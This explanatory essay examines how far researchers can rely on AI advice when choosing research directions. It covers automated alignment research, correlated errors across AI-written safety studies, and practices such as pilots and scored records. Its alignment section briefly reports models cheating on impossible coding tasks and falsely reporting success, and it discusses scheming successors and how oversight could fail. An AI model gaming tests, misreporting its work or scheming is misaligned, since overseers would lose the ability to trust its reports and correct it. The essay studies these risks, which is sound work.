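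Physics World reports that the papers date back to 1980, so "AI" here includes decades of older methods for analysing data. Scientists use these methods where data are plentiful, so their work could become concentrated there even if no AI recommended a topic. James Evans of the University of Chicago co-wrote both this study and the survey, and the two share some measures, so they are not fully independent evidence.

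AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to have had the opposite effect. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They found no such shift in early drug development. The study shows that AI doesn't have to narrow a field, but it is a poor guide to the effect of AI advice, because AlphaFold made neglected proteins easier to study and didn't recommend which ones to choose.

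Human researchers weren't ideally spread across research directions before AI either. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examines how one research programme can attract far too many scientists, despite the rewards for being first elsewhere. The microbiologists who studied phage satellites had all made the same wrong assumption without using AI, and the AI's suggestion contradicted it. But variety also has a drawback, as Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, because whatever keeps scientists exploring different options can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

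### What this changes for one researcher

The researcher choosing between A and B should give more weight to how many people are already working on each than to who suggested it. In the example with 20 laboratories, the next laboratory to choose adds more by picking B once A leads by three laboratories. This threshold depends heavily on the odds. If B could never have more than a 5% chance of success, A would have to lead by 12 before B became the better choice. She will rarely know the odds this well, so she should usually let crowding decide when A and B otherwise look about equally good, but seldom when one looks clearly better.

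Turning down the AI's proposal won't necessarily make her field more varied. A comes from a neighbouring field, and if nobody in her own has tried it, she would add variety by pursuing it. B extends a method she already uses, and several of her colleagues may be extending it too. If A turns out to be the crowded one, she can accept the AI's judgement that it is more promising and still work on B. That choice would also serve her own interests, since a rival is more likely to finish first in a crowded direction.

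She should also be careful about treating A's popularity as evidence for it. If ten laboratories took up A because the same AI proposed it, their choices add little evidence beyond the recommendation she already has.

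## How could mistaken deference build up in AI-driven safety research?

AI safety research studies the kind of system that gives the advice, and companies use their current models to help work out how to train and test the next ones. A poor research direction that people accept this year can therefore affect the model that proposes directions next year. In most other fields, researchers can follow an AI's bad advice without making the AI any worse. If the co-scientist had misled the microbiologists about phage satellites, they would have lost time, but the next version of the co-scientist would have been much the same.

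Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. One leading plan is to hand more of it to AI agents as they improve. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could end with a company deploying a dangerous system while sincerely believing it is safe. The paper argues that unnoticed errors of judgement could lead to this outcome even if no AI sabotages the research.

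### Each generation helps to assess the next

The plan starts with Agent 0, a model that people have good reason to trust. Agent 0 and human researchers study how to align its successor, Agent 1, and combine their findings into an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, that is, not secretly pursuing aims of its own. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agent to manage.

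People do less of the work as the plan proceeds. At first they choose the targets and research directions, while agents write code and run experiments. Later the agents propose directions, invent measures of success and draft the safety assessments. By then people read results and decide where to put resources, much as a funding body does. They may end up deferring to the agents about what to study without ever deciding to.

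Researchers who want to improve an AI's abilities can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. Alignment researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it takes it, so they have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone must then judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts what the model will do when it could cause serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise task, meaning a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

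They put steering a body of research in the same category, since it involves judging whether each direction deserves more effort and whether the directions together cover enough of the problem. The studies of grant panels and untried ideas only partly support this claim, because they mostly show that experts disagree. There is less evidence that experts make the same errors, though reviewers as a group did overrate the AI's ideas in the execution study.

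Bowkis and colleagues argue that science has advanced despite poor judgement because later work often exposes mistakes. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. That belief did little harm in the meantime. But a false belief that a powerful AI is safe could lead a company to deploy it, and the damage the AI causes might be the first clear evidence of the mistake.

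### Why reviewers would miss the errors

Companies train models partly on human ratings of the models' outputs, which makes highly rated kinds of output more common. Reviewers can mark down only the errors they notice, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones they are least likely to catch.

Suppose that 100 AI-written studies contain 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training then reduces each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

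| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 10 | 1.8 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 10 | 8.2 |

The research now contains half as many errors, but reviewers catch 82% fewer and miss only 18% fewer. A laboratory that judged its agents by what reviewers found would think they had become more than five times as reliable. If the agents also wrote ten times as many studies, reviewers would miss 82 errors instead of 10, even if they managed to read everything as carefully as before. The effect could be worse if training taught the agents to make weak results persuasive.

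Reviewers also tend to look for the mistakes people make, so they may miss mistakes that are more typical of an AI. For example, an agent might put the words "scheming test" in the name of a file that the model under test can read, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some later arguments may depend on concepts no human can follow, in which case a reviewer could not find an error in them.

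Current models sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These figures are weak evidence that reviewers would be fooled, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can catch many of today's errors fairly easily. Their prediction is about harder work, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

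### How one bad direction could spread

Suppose the researcher with three months to spend works on AI safety, and her AI's direction A is to measure a model's honesty by its consistency. She would ask the same question in many wordings and count how often the answers agreed. Consistency is a poor proxy for honesty because a model can give the same false answer every time, but the idea is plausible, since people who lie often contradict themselves.

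She accepts A, and a team of agents soon produces 20 studies. The agents find that consistency is easy to measure, that training improves it, and that consistent models do better on existing tests of honesty. These findings may all be true, but the existing tests use questions people can already answer, and on those questions inconsistency often reflects confusion rather than dishonesty. None of the studies covers questions people cannot check, where honesty matters most.

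The company then uses the measure to build its next model, removing inconsistent answers from the training data and rewarding consistent ones. The new model gives more consistent answers, including false ones, and gets the best honesty score so far. It has also read the 20 studies. When the researcher asks it what to work on next, it proposes a more refined measure of consistency and cites a sizeable literature in support. Her colleagues, who have spent a year on the subject, find the proposal sensible.

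Nobody in this example lies, and each decision is reasonable given what people know at the time. Bowkis and colleagues describe one way the mistake spreads. Once agents invent their own measures of success, a flaw in a measure carries over into all later research that tries to improve the score. The effect of the literature is less certain, because a model that has read 20 favourable studies may also have read good criticism of them.

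People could still break the loop. A sceptical colleague could train a small model to tell one lie consistently, then check whether the measure detects it. The measure would miss the lie, and the weakness of direction A would be obvious within days. The damage therefore depends on whether somebody thinks of the right test and runs it before the next model inherits the error.

### How likely is a wrong turn in ten generations?

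Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of taking an undetected wrong turn of this kind. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten generations avoid one is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the chance of at least one wrong turn is 40%. The 5% is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real rate. At 1% per generation, the chance of at least one wrong turn would be 10%, and at 10% it would be 65%.

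The simple calculation leaves out later correction and inherited error, which affect the result in different ways.

| Assumption | At least one wrong turn in ten generations | Still off course after the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors that nobody corrects | 40% | 40% |
| Each later generation has a 20% chance of correcting the error | 40% | 19% |
| Each later generation has a 50% chance of correcting the error | 40% | 9% |
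| One inherited flaw, present in every generation or in none | 5% | 5% |

Correction shortens the time that research stays off course, but it doesn't change the chance of a wrong turn. If a wrong turn only wastes effort, the right-hand column matters more. If it leads a company to deploy a dangerous model, the 40% matters more, because a correction two generations later may come too late. Even then, the chance of a disaster would be lower than 40%, because many wrong turns would never affect a safety assessment, and some of the models that passed a flawed assessment would be safe anyway.

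The 5% risk in the last row looks better than it is. The risk stays at 5% if a single flaw either affects all ten generations or doesn't exist. But if the flaw exists, all ten are wrong together, and the later agents will have trouble finding it because they have it too.

A mixture of the two is more realistic. Suppose the risk is 5% per generation until the first wrong turn, and 30% afterwards because the agents are reasoning from a false belief. The chance of at least one wrong turn is still 40%, but the average number of wrong turns doubles, from 0.5 to 1.

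### When 20 studies are worth two

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Each study leaves some doubt, and if the doubts have a common source, further studies do little to reduce them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent writing ten papers that all present evidence that its successor is safe and all rely on the same theory of how language models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may mislead in the same way.

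A standard formula shows how much information correlated studies lose. Suppose that n studies estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model deceives its users. Their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of the n estimates is:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent studies would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent studies that would be just as informative:

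m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 20 studies with a correlation of 0.5, m is 20 / 10.5, or 1.9, so together they carry about as much information as two independent studies. Adding more hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ. Even 1,000 such studies would be equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones. If the correlation were only 0.1, the 20 studies would be equivalent to about seven.

An error shared by many studies can make a safety assessment much too confident. Suppose that before any research there is a 20% chance that the next model is dangerous. A safe model passes every study, and a dangerous one passes each study half the time. If the model passes ten independent studies, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.02%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten studies is wrong, in which case a dangerous model would pass every one. The chance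 that the model is dangerous then falls only to about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher than before. Another ten studies based on the same theory would leave the 2.5% almost unchanged.

The correlation between AI-written safety studies is unknown, and the nearest measurements come from other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes people already knew. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. At that correlation, three models would be worth about 1.2 independent ones.

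That comparison probably exaggerates how similar the models' faults are. Spiro defined an error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome. When the outcome is surprising, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction, even if they share no bias, so part of the 0.77 comes from the unpredictability of events. The human figures may also come from a different kind of question.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, which is less affected by this problem. One pair of closely related models agreed 97% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. Both findings weaken the case for having each agent assess the next, because the agents would probably come from the same company and become more accurate over time.

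Human reviewers may not be fully independent of the models either. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, people tended to make their largest forecasting errors in the same subject areas as the models. But the comparison covered only five areas, so the resemblance could be due to chance.

### Can experiments keep the research on course?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), because he thinks people can judge much alignment research the way they judge ordinary science. Biologists ask fuzzy questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing or how to interpret it, but new data help correct their answers. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and their record is much worse.

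Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as ordinary science. In one of his examples, researchers gave language models hidden objectives and tested whether auditing techniques could find them. Such experiments run at computer speed, and researchers have far better access to a model's internals than neuroscientists have to a brain's. The test that would expose direction A, which uses a model trained to lie consistently, is this kind of research.

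Some alignment research is conceptual, such as setting overall strategy or arguing that a particular model is safe. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental work first and using it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. If a method works in tests like these, where the answers are known, researchers would have some reason to trust it on questions nobody has answered yet.

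This is a good reply to the claim that review is bound to fail, but it gives less support to letting an AI choose the direction. Carlsmith treats choosing between experiments as ordinary science and setting an overall strategy as conceptual, and the choice between A and B involves both. Science's good record also comes largely from finished work that other scientists tested over many years, not from picking projects in advance. His argument therefore depends on bad directions being discovered soon enough.

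Carlsmith recognises that time may be short. Developers can try again when a mistake spoils an attempt to make an AI more capable, but they may not get a second chance if a mistake undermines the case for a model's safety.

### Does weak research taste matter?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has been optimistic about automated alignment research for years. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. If so, people could supervise AI researchers more capable than themselves. Evaluation may be easier than production for finished work, but experts' poor record of judging untried ideas suggests that this is much less true of research directions.

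Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) gives newer reasons for optimism. Automated tests found much less misconduct in the models Anthropic released in late 2025 than in those it released that May, and simple changes to training were often enough to improve a model's behaviour. Researchers have also found ways to measure progress in several parts of the field, so agents can work towards a score without needing much taste. The automated researchers Chen and colleagues tested worked this way, towards goals people had set in advance.

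Leike accepts that poor research taste may hold the agents back, but suggests that companies could train models on examples of good taste. He also suggests that agents could try many ideas, including dull ones, then keep the best findings and repeat the most interesting experiments many times. He adds that researchers spend only a small part of their time on decisions that require taste.

These remedies work better against random errors than against shared ones. Repeating an experiment can show that a result is real, but all 20 consistency studies could be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. The time a decision takes is also a poor guide to its importance, since the researcher might choose between A and B in an afternoon and then spend three months pursuing the one they chose.

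*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* gives another reason to take human direction seriously. If human and AI effort add up, a large amount of AI labour can make up for weak direction. If they multiply, because people have to direct the AI and judge its output, weak direction lowers the value of all that labour.

A reader replying to Leike's essay warns of correlated errors. Science corrects itself, the reader argues, because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and this safeguard fails if one model or a few closely related models do most of the research. People also cannot check the fuzzy judgements separately, because they occur throughout work that seems crisp. For instance, an agent writing analysis code has to decide what to plot and which patterns to mention.

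One answer is that most of these small choices make little difference, and that for some time people will still review the important results and can correct a shared error once they see it. This is reasonable for errors people can see, but Leike has no solution yet for the others. He acknowledges that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress and doesn't really know why. He also calls present conditions "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

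### Could good deference improve itself?

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers handing nearly everything over to AIs, including the strategy. He thinks there may be a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AIs that people defer to, if good enough, would make their successors wiser, more competent and better aligned, and those successors would do the same for theirs. The first AIs would not have to be perfect, because their flaws would shrink over time, as a ball released anywhere inside a basin rolls towards the bottom.

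In the ten-generation example, this would mean a falling error rate. If the 5% risk halved with each generation, the chance of at least one wrong turn would be about 10% instead of 40%. If the risk grew by a quarter each time, the chance would be about 85%. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as agents become more capable, which would raise the risk.

Greenblatt sets demanding conditions for the first AIs:

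- They must not be scheming, and they must let people correct them or shut them down.
- Their judgement and research ability should roughly match those of the best human experts in AI safety, including on questions where feedback is poor or absent.
- They must really apply those abilities to work that people cannot check.
- They must keep this up through the equivalent of years or decades of human work.

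Current models probably don't have good enough judgement, since the best one barely beat chance at predicting which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Greenblatt also allows for partial deference. If the AIs met every condition except good strategic judgement, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later generation of AIs was ready to make them. He would rather defer to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability, because more capable ones are harder to align.

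Greenblatt guesses that the AIs, if given a good start, would have an over 90% chance of managing the risks. This estimate doesn't cover how likely a good start is. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but doesn't know how it works or how hard it would be to reach. He thinks that deferring in a hurry would be very dangerous, and considers it mainly because competition between AI developers may leave no time for anything better.

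His main doubt about testing resembles the concern of Bowkis and colleagues. In some fields, people might need many months or years to check a project that would have taken them years to do. On conceptual questions, extra effort may not produce a reliable answer. If a company keeps adjusting an AI until people approve of its answers, it may get an AI that imitates human judgement, including the mistakes.

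### What evidence would settle the disagreement?

None of these writers thinks that people can already judge hard, fuzzy research reliably, and they recommend many of the same experiments. They disagree more about the effects of poor judgement. Greenblatt thinks that errors within the range of sensible expert judgement would mostly slow the work down, perhaps by a factor of five. Bowkis and colleagues fear that such errors would produce a convincing but false assessment. Each is right about some research directions. A direction that produces nothing wastes time, but people eventually notice. The consistency measure is more dangerous because its results keep looking good.

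The other main disagreement is about how soon researchers will find errors. Leike expects people to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher well enough to judge it, and Carlsmith expects experiments to provide much of the necessary check. Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst errors to get past both human review and experiments. They propose testing this by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. If the second team found nearly all the errors, including subtle ones, there would be less reason for pessimism. However, deliberate errors might be easier to find than natural ones, because natural errors may also fool the agent that made them.

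Researchers could use finished projects to test how well AIs steer research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and interim documents from a project too recent to be in their training data, then comparing how well agents and people continue it. Greenblatt suggests testing whether AIs can reproduce or improve on conceptual research that safety organisations have never published. Either test would be closer to choosing a research direction than a benchmark is.

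A test of how agents combine evidence is easier to set up. Agents could forecast groups of related events, such as several elections that depend on the same economy. If they treated the events as independent, their forecasts for the whole group would be far too confident, and people would have reason to expect the same fault in the agents' safety assessments.

Finding out whether errors grow or shrink from one generation to the next is harder. Greenblatt proposes training models under better and worse human supervision, then measuring their behaviour on tasks that their supervisors could not have checked but better-informed judges can. If the quality of supervision made little difference, it would be more plausible that good conduct extends to work that humans cannot check. If behaviour got steadily worse as the tasks moved further from what the supervisors could check, a small error in one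 generation would be more likely to grow in the next.

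## Which working practices keep deference in line with reliability?

Experiments on successive generations of AI will take years. A researcher who has to choose a direction this month can only change how she asks for advice, checks it and records how it turns out. Psychologists have tested some of these practices, and the others are supported by arithmetic or common sense.

| Practice | Error it targets | Support | Main cost |
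|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the options before seeing the AI's answer | Over-reliance | Tested, with mixed results | Effort, and perhaps more under-reliance |
| Ask for evidence that is quick to check | Over-reliance | Tested, with fairly consistent results | Checking time, and many claims have no quick check |
| Ask for several directions and the case against each | Over-reliance, and options the AI left out | Tested only indirectly | More to read |
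| Name a result that would end the project | Staying too long with a bad direction | Reasoned, not tested | Good but slow projects may stop early |
| Ask a differently trained model or a person | Mistakes peculiar to one adviser | Second opinions tested, choice of adviser reasoned | A colleague's time |
| Run a pilot | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Reasoned, not tested | Days or weeks of work |
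| Keep a scored record | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Reasoned, not tested | Many cases, and so many contributors |

### Ranking the options first

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists and found that those exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. A researcher who first writes down her own ranking of possible directions, with reasons, can compare the AI's answer with her own. Psychologists call a step like this cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a question before they accept a machine's answer.

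In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one low in them. A simulated AI made suggestions and gave reasons, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

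| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Accuracy across all meals barely changed, which implies that participants with a forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% compared with 72%). The three forcing steps worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than the other two.

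Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but on average liked and trusted them only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. The people who most liked or trusted the design they used tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a researcher who drops a forcing practice because it is tiresome may lose some protection.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that forced pauses helped when users trusted the AI a great deal. When users trusted it too little, a ten-second "AI is thinking" message did not make them use its advice more. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most research on over-reliance has used multiple-choice questions with right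 and wrong answers.

One experiment used a task closer to choosing a research direction, because participants had to produce ideas. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for arguments to support a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half first had to write at least three ideas alone. Those who began alone produced more ideas, and theirs overlapped less with the AI's. They also took about two minutes longer than the others, who finished in under ten. Some of the lower overlap resulted from the design, since they had to write three ideas before using the AI. The experiment did not show that their ideas were better.

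Writing down a ranking before consulting the AI probably suits a student with no ideas of her own better than someone who already prefers B, who could become more stubborn after committing to it on paper. Everett's doctors chose better diagnoses when the AI answered first. But a written ranking also keeps the researcher's estimate separate from the AI's, as the weighting formula requires, and lets her see later how much an hour's conversation changed her mind. Writing the ranking takes an hour at most.

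### Making advice cheap to check

People often accept an AI's answer because checking it would take as much work as finding the answer themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking 731 people to decide which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

In small and medium mazes, drawing the AI's route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people accepted wrong exits less often when the route was drawn. A written route ("left, up, right") did not have this effect, because readers had to trace every step. Fifteen participants saw a route that turned blue wherever it had gone through a wall, and none of them ever accepted a wrong exit. People also relied less on wrong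 answers when they earned 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent. Beck's bonus had no such effect, perhaps because only the top tenth of participants received it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) found the same pattern across 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where the AI's explanation let people verify its answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score worked as well without any explanation. Fok and Weld classified the tasks after they knew the results, which may have made the pattern look neater than it is.

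The claim that "direction A is worth three months" is hard to check directly, even with an explanation. But it depends on smaller claims, such as that a dataset exists, that a method worked on similar material, or that nobody has tried the combination. The researcher can ask the AI to list these claims and give the passage that supports each one.

The researcher should ask the AI for the source passages rather than an explanation of them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about conservation research. The team had made about 30% of the facts wrong. Participants who saw three relevant paragraphs were faster than those given the whole article and about as accurate. Those who saw an AI's explanation were also fast, but they missed more errors. The team had told the AI to justify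 each answer, so it behaved like an adviser defending a recommendation. For complicated answers, the whole article may still be safer.

Checking takes time even with good tools. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Codreanu told Peter Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that every later reader has to repeat this checking. A researcher can spare her colleagues some of the work by keeping her list of claims and passages.

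### Asking for alternatives, objections and a stopping point

If the researcher asks for the best direction, she learns little about the AI's other options. She can instead ask for five directions, with evidence for and against each. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a general version of this idea, called Evaluative AI, in which the machine sets out the evidence on every option without recommending one. The evidence is needed because a ranked list of diagnoses misled radiologists more than any other format Spitzer's team tried.

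Some evidence supports asking an AI to argue against its own advice. *Adjust for Trust* found that reasons against the AI's advice reduced misplaced reliance when users trusted it highly, and that reasons in favour helped when they trusted it little. The researcher distrusts A, so on this evidence she would gain more from a good case for A than from more objections, while a student who is already excited about A would need to hear the objections.

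The wording of the request to check a plan may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the "what if" group most often, although participants found the "what if" exercise more helpful.

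This is weak support for the practice because neither group differed reliably from the people who had no prompt. When the team adjusted for participants' characteristics, those who looked for assumptions were less accurate than people with no prompt. Asking A for its assumptions is still sensible because it produces claims the researcher can check.

She can also write down, before she starts, a result that would make her stop. Without one, she can explain away each disappointment as a minor setback. The AI can suggest this result, but she or a colleague should decide whether it has occurred, because models tend to rate their own proposals favorably. This advice is based on reasoning rather than experiment. Applying the stopping rule strictly would end some good projects that start slowly, particularly in a field whose techniques she is still learning.

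### Choosing a second adviser

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, lists second opinions among the measures that improve reliance. Agreement between advisers who make the same mistakes is weak evidence, as Goldman showed, but disagreement can still be useful.

Suppose an AI picks the better of two directions 70% of the time, and a copy of it repeats the first answer nine times out of ten and otherwise makes a fresh judgment. If the copy agrees, the chance that the choice is right rises only to 71%, whereas agreement from an equally accurate adviser with independent errors would raise it to 84%. If the copy disagrees, the chance falls to 50%, but this happens in only about 4% of cases. Asking the same model twice therefore takes little effort and can reveal an unstable recommendation, but agreement is weak evidence that the recommendation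 is right.

A model from another company is a better choice, though it will share some of the first model's errors. The researcher also has to be careful about what she shows it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave AI models notes from an analysis program and asked them to find security flaws in computer code. When a note falsely indicated that the code contained a necessary safety check, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms about missing checks did no significant harm, because the models looked for the checks and often found them.

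Telling models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success when they asked a model to verify each note separately and then showed it the notes that had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances. Another model improved by only half as much, and that gain could be due to chance. If the result carries over to research proposals, the researcher should give A's claims to the checking model one at a time. Reassuring claims, such as "this method is well established", need checking most.

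A colleague from the relevant field may know practical facts that no model has read, such as which published method nobody can get to work. The researcher should ask for the colleague's opinion before sharing the AI's recommendation. If they disagree, discussing it may reveal that one of them misread the proposal, as happened with some pairs in *TASTE*.

### When a pilot is worth its cost

A pilot produces evidence about the direction itself. Suppose direction A has a 30% chance of being worth 100 points and is otherwise worth nothing, while direction B is certain to be worth 35. A is worth 30 on average, so without more information the researcher should choose B.

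She could first run a pilot that costs 3 points and gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether A is good or bad. Its value follows in four steps:

1. The pilot succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.
2. If it succeeds, the chance that A works rises to 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%. A is then worth 63 on average, so she chooses A.
3. If it fails, the chance that A works drops to 0.06 / 0.62 = 10%. A is then worth about 10, so she chooses B and gets 35.
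4. Her average result is 0.38 × 63.2 + 0.62 × 35 = 45.7, or 42.7 after the cost of the pilot.

The pilot therefore gains her 7.7 points over choosing B immediately. If B's 35 points accumulate evenly over 13 weeks, the 3 points she gives up to run the pilot equal about one week's work. The pilot would no longer be worth running if any one of these figures changed enough.

| The pilot only breaks even if | Figure in the example |
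|---|---|
| it costs 10.7 points, or about four weeks | 3 points |
| it is right 62.5% of the time | 80% |
| A's chance of working is as low as 17% or as high as 61% | 30% |
| it recognises only 40% of good directions, though it still rejects 80% of bad ones | 80% of each |

A pilot is worth running when A's chance is between 17% and 61%, which makes it less urgent to decide how far to defer. If the researcher gives A a 20% chance and the AI gives it 50%, the pilot is worth running on either estimate. A second pilot of the same kind would not be worth running, because the first leaves A's chance at either 63% or 10%, both outside the range.

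The 80% is the least certain number in the example. Nobody knows how well a short pilot predicts the success of a research direction, and a pilot can easily test the wrong thing, as an experiment on cell lines may for a cancer drug. A beginner in A's field might also fail at a good direction because she lacks practice, which would make her pilot much better at rejecting bad directions than at recognising good ones.

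Pilots also compete with one another for time. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes that the team recruited them through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Codreanu also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not assess whether the hypotheses were any good. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can test.

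A laboratory with a long queue could let an AI help choose what to pilot, since a mistaken choice wastes a week instead of three months. The laboratory should not rank proposals only by their chance of success. The same pilot adds 1.8 points to a proposal with a 20% chance of earning 100 points, but 14.9 to one with a 10% chance of earning 400. About half of the scientists in the survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so a laboratory may have to look deliberately for unlikely but valuable proposals.

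### Keeping a scored record

To find out how reliable the AI is, the researcher has to write down its predictions before the results arrive. She should keep separate records for decisions about which experiment to run next, which approach to take and which problem to work on, because skill at one may not carry over to another. She should also record advice she rejected wherever she can learn the outcome.

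If the AI gives its predictions as probabilities, the researcher can use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An AI that gives an experiment an 80% chance of success scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, so a useful adviser has to score lower than that.

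For a choice between two directions, she can simply count how often the AI picks the better one. Suppose that its true rate is 60%, and she wants to distinguish it from a coin. She accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula uses 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

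| AI's true accuracy | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

If each comparison required two three-month projects, a researcher working alone would need 97 years to complete 194 comparisons. To show that the AI is a better judge than she is, she would need about 360, assuming that it is right 70% of the time, she is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Small predictions are more practical to test. At four a week, she could score 194 forecasts of experimental results in a year, though she would learn little from them about how well the AI chooses problems.

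Researchers could pool their records, but cases from the same laboratory resemble each other. If 20 laboratories each supplied ten comparisons, and results within each laboratory had a correlation of 0.1, the 200 comparisons would provide only about as much information as 105 independent ones. The laboratories would also have to agree on what counts as the better direction and report embarrassing cases as well as successes.

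When the AI's proposed direction and an alternative look about equally good, laboratories could toss a coin and pursue only one. They would then pool their results to compare how often the AI's choices and the alternatives succeed. This takes less work per case than pursuing both directions but requires more cases. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 40% would take about 775 projects.

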